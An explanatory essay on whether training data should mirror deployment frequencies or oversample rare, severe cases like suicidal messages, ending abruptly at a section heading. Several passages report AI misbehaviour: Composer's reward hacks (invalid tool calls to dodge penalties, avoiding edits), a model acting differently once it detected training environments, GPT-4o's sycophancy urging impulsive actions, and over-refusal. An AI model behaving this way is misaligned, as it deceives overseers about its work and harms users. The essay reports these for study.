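# When training data should mirror deployment frequencies and when it should oversample the extremes

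## The choice between typical and rare cases in training data

The developer of a machine-learning model decides how many training examples of each kind to include. The obvious rule is to match the frequencies expected in deployment, so if a tenth of the requests to a chatbot will concern cooking, a tenth of its training examples should too. But when mishandling a rare situation would do great harm, a developer may want to include far more examples of it than this rule would give.

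The *deployment distribution*, p, is how often each kind of input occurs when the model is in real use. The *training mixture*, q, is the share of each kind of example in the training data. The *base rate* of a kind of input is its share of real inputs. A developer *oversamples* a kind of input by giving it a larger share of the training mixture than its base rate.

The deployment distribution of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is partly public. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%. The distribution also changes over time, with work-related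 messages falling from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The sample leaves out deleted conversations, people who give their age as under 18, and anyone who opted out of sharing data for training, so even a careful measurement is incomplete, and some of the missing conversations may be the ones where problems occur.

### Five messages in ten thousand

A message from someone who is thinking about suicide is a *rare safety-critical case*, meaning that it is uncommon but a wrong response does serious harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that about 0.15% of weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

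A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of this kind on average, but could easily contain two or eight by chance. OpenAI put psychosis and mania at 0.01% of messages, so a sample of that size would contain one such message on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none.

Even this small share of users amounts to a large number of people. The Decoder, in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, applied the 0.15% to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the share has held steady, that would be 1.8 million people.

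OpenAI calls its estimates provisional, and rare cases are hard to count because false positives can outnumber them. If five of 10,000 messages are real cases, a classifier that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag those five and about a hundred others. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. So a developer who wants to copy the base rate of a rare case knows it only roughly.

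### Average loss, and two ways to change it

Training adjusts a model so as to lower its *loss*, a number that is high when a response is bad. To get the average loss under p, take the loss on each kind of input, multiply it by how often that kind occurs in use, and add everything up:

average loss under p = Σ p(x) · loss(x)

Training on a mixture q lowers the average loss with each case x weighted by q(x), its share of the training data, instead of p(x), its frequency in deployment. If q equals p, the developer is minimising the average loss that users will experience.

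That average can rank models in a way few people would accept. In a simple example, the loss is 1 for a bad response and 0 for a good one, and 0.05% of messages come from suicidal users. Model A answers every ordinary message well and fails every suicidal user, so its average loss under p is 0.0005. Model B answers every suicidal user well but fails one ordinary message in a thousand, so its average loss is about 0.001, about twice A's. If suicidal messages are raised to 5% of the mixture, a hundred times their base rate, the ranking reverses, because A's average rises to 0.05 and B's falls slightly to 0.00095.

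The developer could get the same reversal without changing the mixture by counting each failure on a suicidal message as a hundred failures. This weights the examples already drawn instead of changing which ones are drawn.

A developer can also oversample rare cases and then weight the loss to cancel the oversampling. If suicidal messages make up 0.05% of deployment traffic but 5% of the training data, the developer multiplies the loss on each one by the *importance weight* p(x)/q(x), its deployment frequency divided by its training frequency. Here that is 0.0005/0.05, or one hundredth. For ordinary messages the weight is 0.9995/0.95, or about 1.05. The weighted sum is then the average loss under p. This lets the developer train on many rare cases while still optimizing for the deployment average, so the training mixture and the target can be chosen separately.

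In theory, drawing an example twice is equivalent to doubling its loss. In practice the two differ because each training step computes the gradient (the direction in which to nudge the model) from a small random batch, not the whole dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods give the same objective over the full dataset, but that weighting gives noisier gradients when training goes batch by batch. In the case of the suicidal messages, a batch of 1,000 random messages contains half a case on average. About 61% of batches have none, and when one does appear, its weight of 100 gives that single message about a tenth of the batch's total weight. If cases are instead drawn at 5%, every batch has around fifty.

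Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation, pairing English–Czech (56 million sentence pairs) with English–Romanian (600,000). The variance in gradient size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling, and the model learned faster with oversampling. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss. But when the researchers oversampled Romanian very heavily alongside French, the model overfitted, improving on the Romanian sentences it had seen while getting worse on new ones. To remedy this, they oversampled heavily at the start and then returned to proportional sampling. Compared with proportional sampling throughout, this raised the score for the languages with the least data by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and lowered it for the languages with the most data by 0.2 points.

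The variance result depends only on how imbalanced the data is, so it applies to suicidal crises as well as to languages. The overfitting probably carries over too, because a few hundred expert-written answers are easy to memorise when they are repeated until they fill 5% of a large mixture.

### The stages of post-training

A language model goes through several rounds of training, and the developer chooses a new mixture of data for each. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. All later training is *post-training*, which turns the model into an assistant or an agent.

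Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. Next comes *preference training*, in which the model sees better and worse responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the better ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says this stage shapes taste well but correctness poorly, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them.

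In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the prompts and a scoring rule, but not the answers. *What Broke & Why* points out that this stage cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If a model never responds well to a rare case, such as a person in crisis, adding more of those prompts to reinforcement learning gives it no good responses to reward. Those responses have to come from an earlier stage of training.

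*Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the smaller of its two reasoning models, safety prompts make up about 4% of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples and about 6% of the 200,000 preference-training prompts. The roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts have no safety category, only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Yet the larger model's safety score rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 68.8 after it, and to 83.6 after a longer run on the same dataset. Some of the general-chat prompts may have touched on safety, so this is not clear evidence that the gains came from training on other subjects, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a model's behaviour directly from its training mixture.

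The mix of data the model learns from also differs somewhat from the listed shares. *Olmo 3* had its smaller model try each reinforcement-learning prompt eight times and removed those it got right more than 62.5% of the time. During training, *Olmo 3* also dropped any prompt whose responses all earned the same reward, since those give no direction for improvement. A rare case that the model already handles well every time would therefore drop out of training, whatever its listed share. *Olmo 3* also departed from real frequencies for common cases, by thinning out simple greetings and requests for images in logs of real chats.

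A developer can also revise the mixture during training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large language model, describes reinforcement learning in several stages. Between stages, the team looked for the model's weakest behaviours, generated data aimed at them and reweighted the datasets. The team added safety data only in the later stages, including *red-team* prompts, which people or models write to provoke harmful behaviour.

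### How OpenAI trained and tested for the rare case

OpenAI targeted sensitive conversations by writing detailed guides to what they look like and what good and bad responses to them are, then post-training the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped, some by writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts and others by rating responses from different models. When it published these results, OpenAI did not say what share of the training mixture such conversations made up or which stage of post-training used the clinicians' responses.

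It did publish results from live traffic and from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The fourth column below is calculated from the third.

| Area | Share of messages | Acceptable responses on the hard test, before and after | Fall in hard-test failures | Estimated fall in failures in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% | about 61% | 65% |
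| Psychosis, mania and related | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% | about 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% | about 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were hard, so the 91% does not mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. The company describes the conversations as "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses" and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the tests were built around cases that existing models were getting wrong. This probably makes the results in the "after" column look better than they should. A student retested on only the questions they missed tends to score higher, even after learning little. The same effect may partly explain why failures fell further on the hard tests than in live traffic in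 two of the three areas.

OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in the live figures for suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards. Over the same period, it was also rerouting some sensitive conversations to safer models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from training data. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 52% fewer undesired responses on hard suicide and self-harm conversations. This also suggests that the new model improved, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

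Hard tests can show a model getting worse when live traffic does not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, includes simulated conversations in which an adversarial program plays a user at risk of self-harm. The share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live experiments and said it would look into the discrepancy. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported estimates from roughly representative traffic alongside results from the hard tests.

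More training on rare cases could also worsen responses for other users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after further training with clinicians, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on hard tests. OpenAI says it aimed to do this "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". It checked one part of the update, short notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to the next, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats.

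### Four positions

One approach is to match deployment by training on what people actually send, so that the model minimises its loss in use and stays *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities agree with the frequencies that occur. A second is to oversample rare cases, because five examples in 10,000 teach too little about a mistake that can kill someone. A third is to calculate the share of each kind of case from how much it matters and how hard it is to learn, and to use importance weights to correct for the distortion. A fourth is to choose data by how its lessons generalise to situations it never contained, rather than by frequency.

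## The case for matching deployment

People who favour matching deployment can still believe that some mistakes are worse than others. They argue that how often something happens is separate from how much it matters, and that the training mixture should reflect only how often it happens. A developer who wants a model to take extra care with suicidal users can build that into the reward, the example answers or the rule for acting on a probability. Oversampling those users would teach the model that they make up a larger share of its users than they do.

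### What a random sample gives

A developer can estimate a model's average loss under p by averaging its loss over messages drawn at random from real traffic. Chance will make any one estimate a little too high or too low, but these errors cancel over many such samples. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*.

A sample with extra rare cases estimates a different average from the one in deployment, which is why oversampling reversed the ranking of models A and B in the earlier example. Importance weights can undo this, but only if the developer knows the base rate. If 0.1% of messages are suicidal but the developer believes 0.05% are, each suicidal message gets half the weight it should.

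Developers can sample at random without knowing what kinds of requests users make, and the sample tends to match the proportions in real traffic. If one user in a thousand pastes in a blood test and asks whether to worry, about one in a thousand sampled users will do the same, even if nobody at the company has identified that kind of request. Because the proportions match, developers can also forecast failure rates from a random sample of ordinary traffic.

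The number of rare examples depends on the size of the sample as well as the base rate. Five messages in 10,000 may be too few to learn from, but some products can supply much larger samples. Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Something that happens once in a million requests would happen over 400 times a day. Somebody would still have to find those cases and decide what a good response looked like.

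### How oversampling shifts the odds

Take an ambiguous message such as "I can't do this any more". It might come from someone in a suicidal crisis or from someone fighting with a spreadsheet. Write w for the wording. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is:

P(crisis | w) / P(ordinary | w) = [P(w | crisis) / P(w | ordinary)] × [P(crisis) / P(ordinary)]

The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, the odds of a crisis once the wording is known. The first factor on the right is how many times more likely the wording is in a crisis than otherwise. The last factor, the *prior odds*, depends only on the base rate.

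Oversampling changes the prior odds and leaves the first factor alone, as long as the added crisis messages resemble the real ones. If the share of crisis messages goes from p in deployment to q in the training mixture, the posterior odds for every message rise by the same factor:

[q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If 0.05% of real messages come from people in crisis, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999. If the developer raises their share to 10% of the training data, the odds become 1 to 9, about 222 times higher. If a message's wording is ten times as likely from someone in crisis as from anyone else, the posterior odds are 10 to 1,999 in real traffic, a probability of about 0.5%, and 10 to 9 in the training data, or about 53%. A model that fits its training data perfectly will treat the sender as more likely than not to be in crisis, and in deployment it will be wrong about 199 of every 200 such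 messages.

The size of the error depends on how clear the message is, and ambiguous messages are the ones that cause trouble. If the wording were a million times more likely in a crisis than otherwise, the odds of a crisis would be about 500 to 1 in real traffic and 111,000 to 1 in the mixture, and any sensible response would be the same for both.

For a classifier that outputs a probability, the shift is easy to reverse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another. In the example, this means dividing the odds by 222. The proof assumes that the base rate changes but the mix of messages within each kind stays the same. Prompts that clinicians or red-teamers write for training may well break that assumption, since they can be more explicit or more devious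 than what real users type.

### Costs belong in the threshold

A 0.5% chance that someone is suicidal may still deserve a careful answer. Elkan's paper explains how to get one without touching the mixture.

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (treating an ordinary message as a crisis) and c_FN the cost of a miss. Correct responses cost nothing. If the probability of a crisis is P, treating the message as a crisis has an expected cost of (1 − P) · c_FP, and treating it as ordinary has an expected cost of P · c_FN. The first is lower whenever P is above

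c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The ambiguous message, at 0.5%, is well above it, so the model should respond with care even though the user is almost certainly fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

A developer who both oversamples crises in training and sets a low threshold for acting counts the same concern twice. If the model has learned from the 10% mixture and acts at 0.1%, then wording that is equally common in crises and elsewhere gets a crisis probability of 10%, a hundred times the threshold. The model would act even on wording a hundred times rarer in a crisis than elsewhere, so someone asking for a soup recipe gets a crisis hotline.

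Elkan showed that oversampling and leaving the threshold at 50% can have the same effect as moving the threshold. For a learner that acts at 50%, multiplying the number of ordinary examples by c_FP/c_FN gives the right decisions for those costs. A mixture that multiplies the odds by 222 therefore treats a miss as 222 times worse than a false alarm. A developer who chose 10% because it was a round number has made that judgment without noticing, and would have to retrain the model to change it.

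Elkan also doubted that rebalancing improves learning much. A Bayesian classifier learns a model of each class separately, so adding more of one class changes little except the estimated base rate. Rebalancing also usually has little effect on how a decision tree grows. Elkan did find that natural frequencies cause serious problems when all classes but one are rare, because the standard pruning step of C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, then often cuts the tree down to a single node that predicts the common class for every example. In that case, Elkan advised skipping the pruning and leaving the data unchanged.

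### What rebalancing did to clinical risk models

Medical researchers often rebalance their data when the condition they want to predict is rare. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) compared rebalancing with leaving the data unchanged. They tried three ways of making the two classes equal in size: discarding common cases at random, duplicating rare ones, and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

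Their case study used 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, about a fifth of them malignant. The researchers fitted logistic regressions, which here predicted the probability of cancer from a weighted sum of the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. All the models ranked patients about equally well, giving a patient with cancer a higher risk than one without about 79% or 80% of the time. But the models trained on rebalanced data overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold. That is close to what the odds formula predicts, since the training set had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one.

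At a cutoff of 50%, the unbalanced model caught only about 30% of the cancers, a problem that rebalancing is meant to fix. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, its results fell in the same range as those of the rebalanced models, which caught 69% to 75% of cancers and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of benign tumours. Using the rebalanced models to refer everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than referring nobody, given the relative harms of missed cancers and unnecessary referrals implied by that cutoff.

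Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, varying the amount of data, the number of predictors and the rarity of the condition. They measured miscalibration with the *calibration intercept*, the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. A negative number means the predictions are too high. The middle column below is calculated from the odds formula.

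| Share of patients with the condition | Intercept expected after balancing the classes | Median intercept observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. So most of the damage comes from the change in base rate, and the researchers could correct it by adding a constant fitted on the original data. Rebalancing and then correcting is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves the ranking. In the simulations, rebalancing never improved the median ranking score, and discarding common cases often made it worse.

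These results all came from logistic regression, a simple method. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with eight types of model, including neural networks and tree ensembles. Ranking changed little, mostly for the worse, and calibration generally deteriorated. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, duplicating the rare cases left one model's ranking score at 0.83 but raised its mean squared error from 0.027 to 0.162.

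In one case, however, rebalancing helped a model tell patients apart. The task was predicting dangerously low blood sugar in intensive care, using the largest of the ten datasets and the one with the rarest condition: 1.85% of 3.7 million readings were low. Discarding common cases improved the model's ranking score from 0.88 to 0.91 but made its probabilities much worse. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with so much data, thinning out the majority may have changed how the trees split.

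Neither group tested a condition rarer than 1%, and signs of suicidal thinking are twenty times rarer than that in ChatGPT's traffic. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expect the calibration problem to persist at lower rates, and the odds formula supports this. It is less clear whether the ranking would also hold up with so few cases. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal classes, so a milder ratio might do less damage than they found.

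### A model that writes text

A clinical risk model produces a probability, and a doctor decides what to do with it. How much of the case for matching deployment applies to a chatbot, which produces text with no probability attached?

The change in base rate probably affects the model's behavior, at least in supervised fine-tuning. A model that learns by imitation lowers its loss by matching the frequencies of responses in its data. Suppose the examples contain a crisis response whenever the writer was in crisis and an ordinary response otherwise. A model trained on matched data would then give the crisis response to the ambiguous message about 0.5% of the time, and one trained on the 10% mixture would give it about 53% of the time. The second model would often alarm people who were only tired of working on spreadsheets. A related failure is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless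 request because it looks harmful.

But the matched model is also wrong. By Elkan's rule, a message with a 0.5% chance of coming from a suicidal user should get a careful answer every time. This model gives one about once in 200 tries, because it copies the frequencies in its training data without weighing how harmful each mistake would be. The developer can fix this by changing the example answers. A good reply to "I can't do this any more" might offer help with the task and also ask whether the person is all right. If every training message with that wording is paired with such a reply, the model learns to give it regardless of the base rate. The ideal responses that clinicians wrote for OpenAI could serve as these replies, whatever the proportions of the training mixture.

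In reinforcement learning, costs can go into the reward. Cursor's autocomplete is a clear example. Programmers find bad suggestions distracting, so Cursor wanted Tab to make one only when the chance of acceptance was high enough. One option was a separate classifier to screen suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, was using something like this in 2022, and it showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues chose to train the threshold into Tab itself. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

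0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. This is Elkan's rule again, with a false alarm costing 0.25 and a miss costing 0.75. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The frequencies in the training data matter even when the reward accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Tab's threshold for showing a suggestion, a 25% chance of acceptance, is accurate because Tab was trained on real requests. If Cursor had skewed the training data so that the odds of acceptance were three times higher than in real use, the same reward would have lowered the threshold to a true acceptance rate of 10%.

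A bigger limitation is that the clinical studies tested only whether a model could recognise a rare case. A chatbot also has to respond well to a person in crisis, over many turns, and extra examples might teach that even if they don't improve recognition. The studies don't show whether extra examples do this, so they support matching less strongly for a chatbot than for a risk score.

### Composer

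Cursor has also applied the matching principle to a much larger model, Composer 2, a coding agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a task. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a "core tenet" of its training was to copy real users' problems as closely as possible. Cursor's researchers wanted to reduce *train-test mismatch*, the difference between the situations a model trains on and those it later encounters.

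Cursor matched the mix of reinforcement-learning tasks to the most common uses of its product. The model trained with the same tools it would have in deployment, connected to a copy of Cursor's servers. Cursor also built a private test, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular public benchmark. Its instructions are also vaguer and shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public tests.

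Realistic training environments matter partly because models can exploit unrealistic ones. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor described a model that could sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaved differently in training than in production.

Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Cursor's own testing, this training raised the CursorBench score from 36.0 to 61.3. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller, from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench. The largest gain was on the tasks most like the training data, as one would expect if matching works. But Cursor did not train a second model on a mismatched mixture for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the match and how much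 from the amount of training. CursorBench also reflects the work of Cursor's engineers, who may not be typical customers.

Cursor did not fully match deployment either, since it gave more weight to harder problems late in training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version came to solve most of its training problems. The team then selected and created harder ones during the run, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. Some of these tasks asked the model to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. A user might not mind either trick, but both show that an artificial task can reward something other than the skill its designers intended.

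### Training on live users

The user is the hardest part of deployment to copy. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer far more easily than the programmer using it, and that any model of the user introduces errors. They therefore trained on interactions with real users.

Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' everyday interactions with the current version of Composer, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got much worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on the current model's behaviour, and feedback on an older version gradually stops applying.

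Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different models. The improved version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor's post gives no margins of error, but they were measured on real work, unlike benchmark scores.

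The training also produced *reward hacks*, behaviours that raise the reward without doing the job. Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. Discarding those examples had also created a mismatch with deployment, because it removed from the training data a kind of failure that users still encountered.

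In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just scores higher, whereas real users who can't get their work done will complain, so each hack becomes "a bug report". This argument is persuasive for the two hacks they describe, because both affected many users and the second showed up in a basic statistic. But a hack that affected five conversations in 10,000 would barely move the averages, and users wouldn't report a hack they enjoyed.

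### Learning from conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta argue for matching deployment when training chatbots in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They object that most post-training data records paid annotators' judgments of isolated prompts. Real users have longer histories and changing needs, and they often explain what was wrong with an answer.

To see how often users give feedback, the team used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were second attempts with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. After the fifth turn, the figure was 83%. Outright praise made up only 1.25%.

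Jin and colleagues turned this into training data in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites a disappointing answer using the user's follow-up, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. This method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of that user's past preferences. This method won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, and beat the other training methods they tried.

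The reasoning result is weak evidence about real users, however. No public dataset contained people's corrections of a model's mathematics, so the researchers simulated them with 10,000 wrong solutions and comments pointing to the faulty step. The chat experiments used real requests from stored logs, but a different model regenerated the assistant's replies. The researchers also found it essential to filter the data for quality. The training data was therefore quite different from a random sample of real use.

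*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a different Meta experiment, trained a reward model on user approval alone. The model learned to predict which responses people would love from a million conversations, a tenth of which had a "love" reaction from the user. It gave high scores to warm, emotional language and often to farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

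### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI ran into a more serious version of this problem in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

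A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

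This is serious evidence for critics of matching. Ordinary users, in normal use, rewarded a tendency that could hurt some of them, and a test on ordinary users then did not detect it.

Defenders of matching reply that the fault lay in the reward, not the prompts. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had sampled the wrong conversations. The same conversations, graded by someone who marked down flattery, would have trained the model away from it. OpenAI's proposed remedy was also a change to the reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Thumbs-up data is also hardly a matched sample, because it comes only from people who choose to click.

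The reply is right about the mechanism, but it somewhat weakens the case for matching deployment. Much of the appeal of training on live users, for Cursor and Meta alike, is that users supply the grades along with the prompts. This works fairly well in programming because the code either runs or doesn't, and users tend to remove edits that cause trouble. But someone in a manic episode who hears that their business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and never take it back. For conversations like that, the developer can still match the prompts to deployment but has to get the grades from somewhere else.

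The same goes for testing. The A/B test may have measured quite accurately how much people liked the update, but OpenAI also needed to know how often the model was encouraging a bad decision. That required a separate measure of sycophancy, applied to the same traffic, and OpenAI's launch process did not include one at the time. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests.

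## The case for oversampling rare and severe cases

People who favour oversampling can accept that it teaches a model the wrong frequencies. They worry more about a model that has never learned to handle a dangerous situation, because accurate frequencies are little use if the model identifies a crisis and then responds badly. They also doubt that a sample matching deployment frequencies contains enough dangerous cases to teach a good response.

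### Frequency times severity

A developer can estimate how much harm comes from each kind of request by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm = frequency × failure rate × harm per failure

The figures in this table are invented. One unit of harm is the harm done by one bad answer to an everyday question.

| Kind of request | Requests per million | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
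|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 999,499 | 2% | 1 | about 20,000 |
| Messages from suicidal users | 500 | 10% | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 1 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Everyday questions produce more than 99% of the failures but only about 12% of the harm. Halving their failure rate would prevent about 10,000 units of harm, while halving it for suicidal users, who send only one message in 2,000, would prevent 25,000. A training mixture of a million examples that matched deployment frequencies would include only 501 examples that weren't everyday questions.

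The conclusion is only as reliable as the severity estimates. If helping with a weapon were 100,000 times worse than a bad everyday answer instead of a million times, the last row would drop from 100,000 to 10,000, the smallest in the table. No developer can measure that severity ratio to within a factor of ten. The row for suicidal users is more robust to errors in the estimate, because it outweighs everyday questions as long as failing a suicidal user is more than about 400 times worse than a bad everyday answer.

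Those who favor matching deployment frequencies can accept all of this without changing the training mixture. They can account for severity in the threshold for acting, as Elkan advised, or in the loss or the reward. But the model still has to learn from a few dangerous examples among many ordinary ones.

### The curse of rarity

Almost all driving is uneventful, so developers of self-driving cars face an extreme form of this problem. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that uneventful driving also makes it harder to learn from the dangerous moments.

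The gradient at each training step is an average over a batch of samples. Liu and Feng divide these samples into critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and ordinary ones. In their analysis, ordinary samples contribute nothing on average to learning about safety, but each one still changes the gradient slightly, and these changes don't quite cancel in a finite batch.

Write ρ for the share of samples that are critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. They prove that both are right on average and that the usual estimate is never the less noisy of the two. If ordinary and critical samples push equally hard, then

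variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the critical-only estimate

When one sample in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance.

A simplified case shows how much data is needed. Suppose every critical sample pushes the model by 1 in the right direction, and every ordinary sample pushes it by 1 in a random direction. The useful part of the average push is ρ, and the noise in an average of n samples is about 1/√n. The noise shrinks to the size of the useful part when n reaches 1/ρ², which is a trillion samples if ρ is one in a million. If the algorithm ignores the ordinary samples, the noise is only about √(ρ/n), and n has to reach only 1/ρ, or a million. At the 0.05% rate of suicidal messages, the figures are four million and 2,000. More ordinary data does help, but quadrupling it only halves the noise.

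The million-fold figure probably overstates the problem for much of training. It assumes that ordinary samples produce large updates to the network's settings that cancel out on average. Liu and Feng defend the assumption of large updates by pointing to the start of training, when the settings are random, but that is also when a car has the most to learn from ordinary driving. Once the car drives well in ordinary conditions, those samples produce smaller updates and add less noise. Developers of language models can also remove some of the noise directly. The Olmo 3 team did something like this when it dropped prompts whose responses all earned the same reward.

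Deciding which samples count as critical is difficult. Liu and Feng warn against using crashes alone, because a car also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may begin with a long stretch of uneventful driving from which the car learns nothing. By the same logic, a chatbot's developer would want both crisis conversations that went well and ones that went badly. Liu and Feng also note that a car that overestimates how often other drivers behave dangerously becomes too cautious, much like a chatbot that refuses too often.

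Besides training on critical events, they suggest two remedies. A system might reason from ordinary events to dangerous ones, as people seem to do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. Or engineers could make critical events less common, for example with roadside sensors that detect what is around corners.

### Removing the strongest storms

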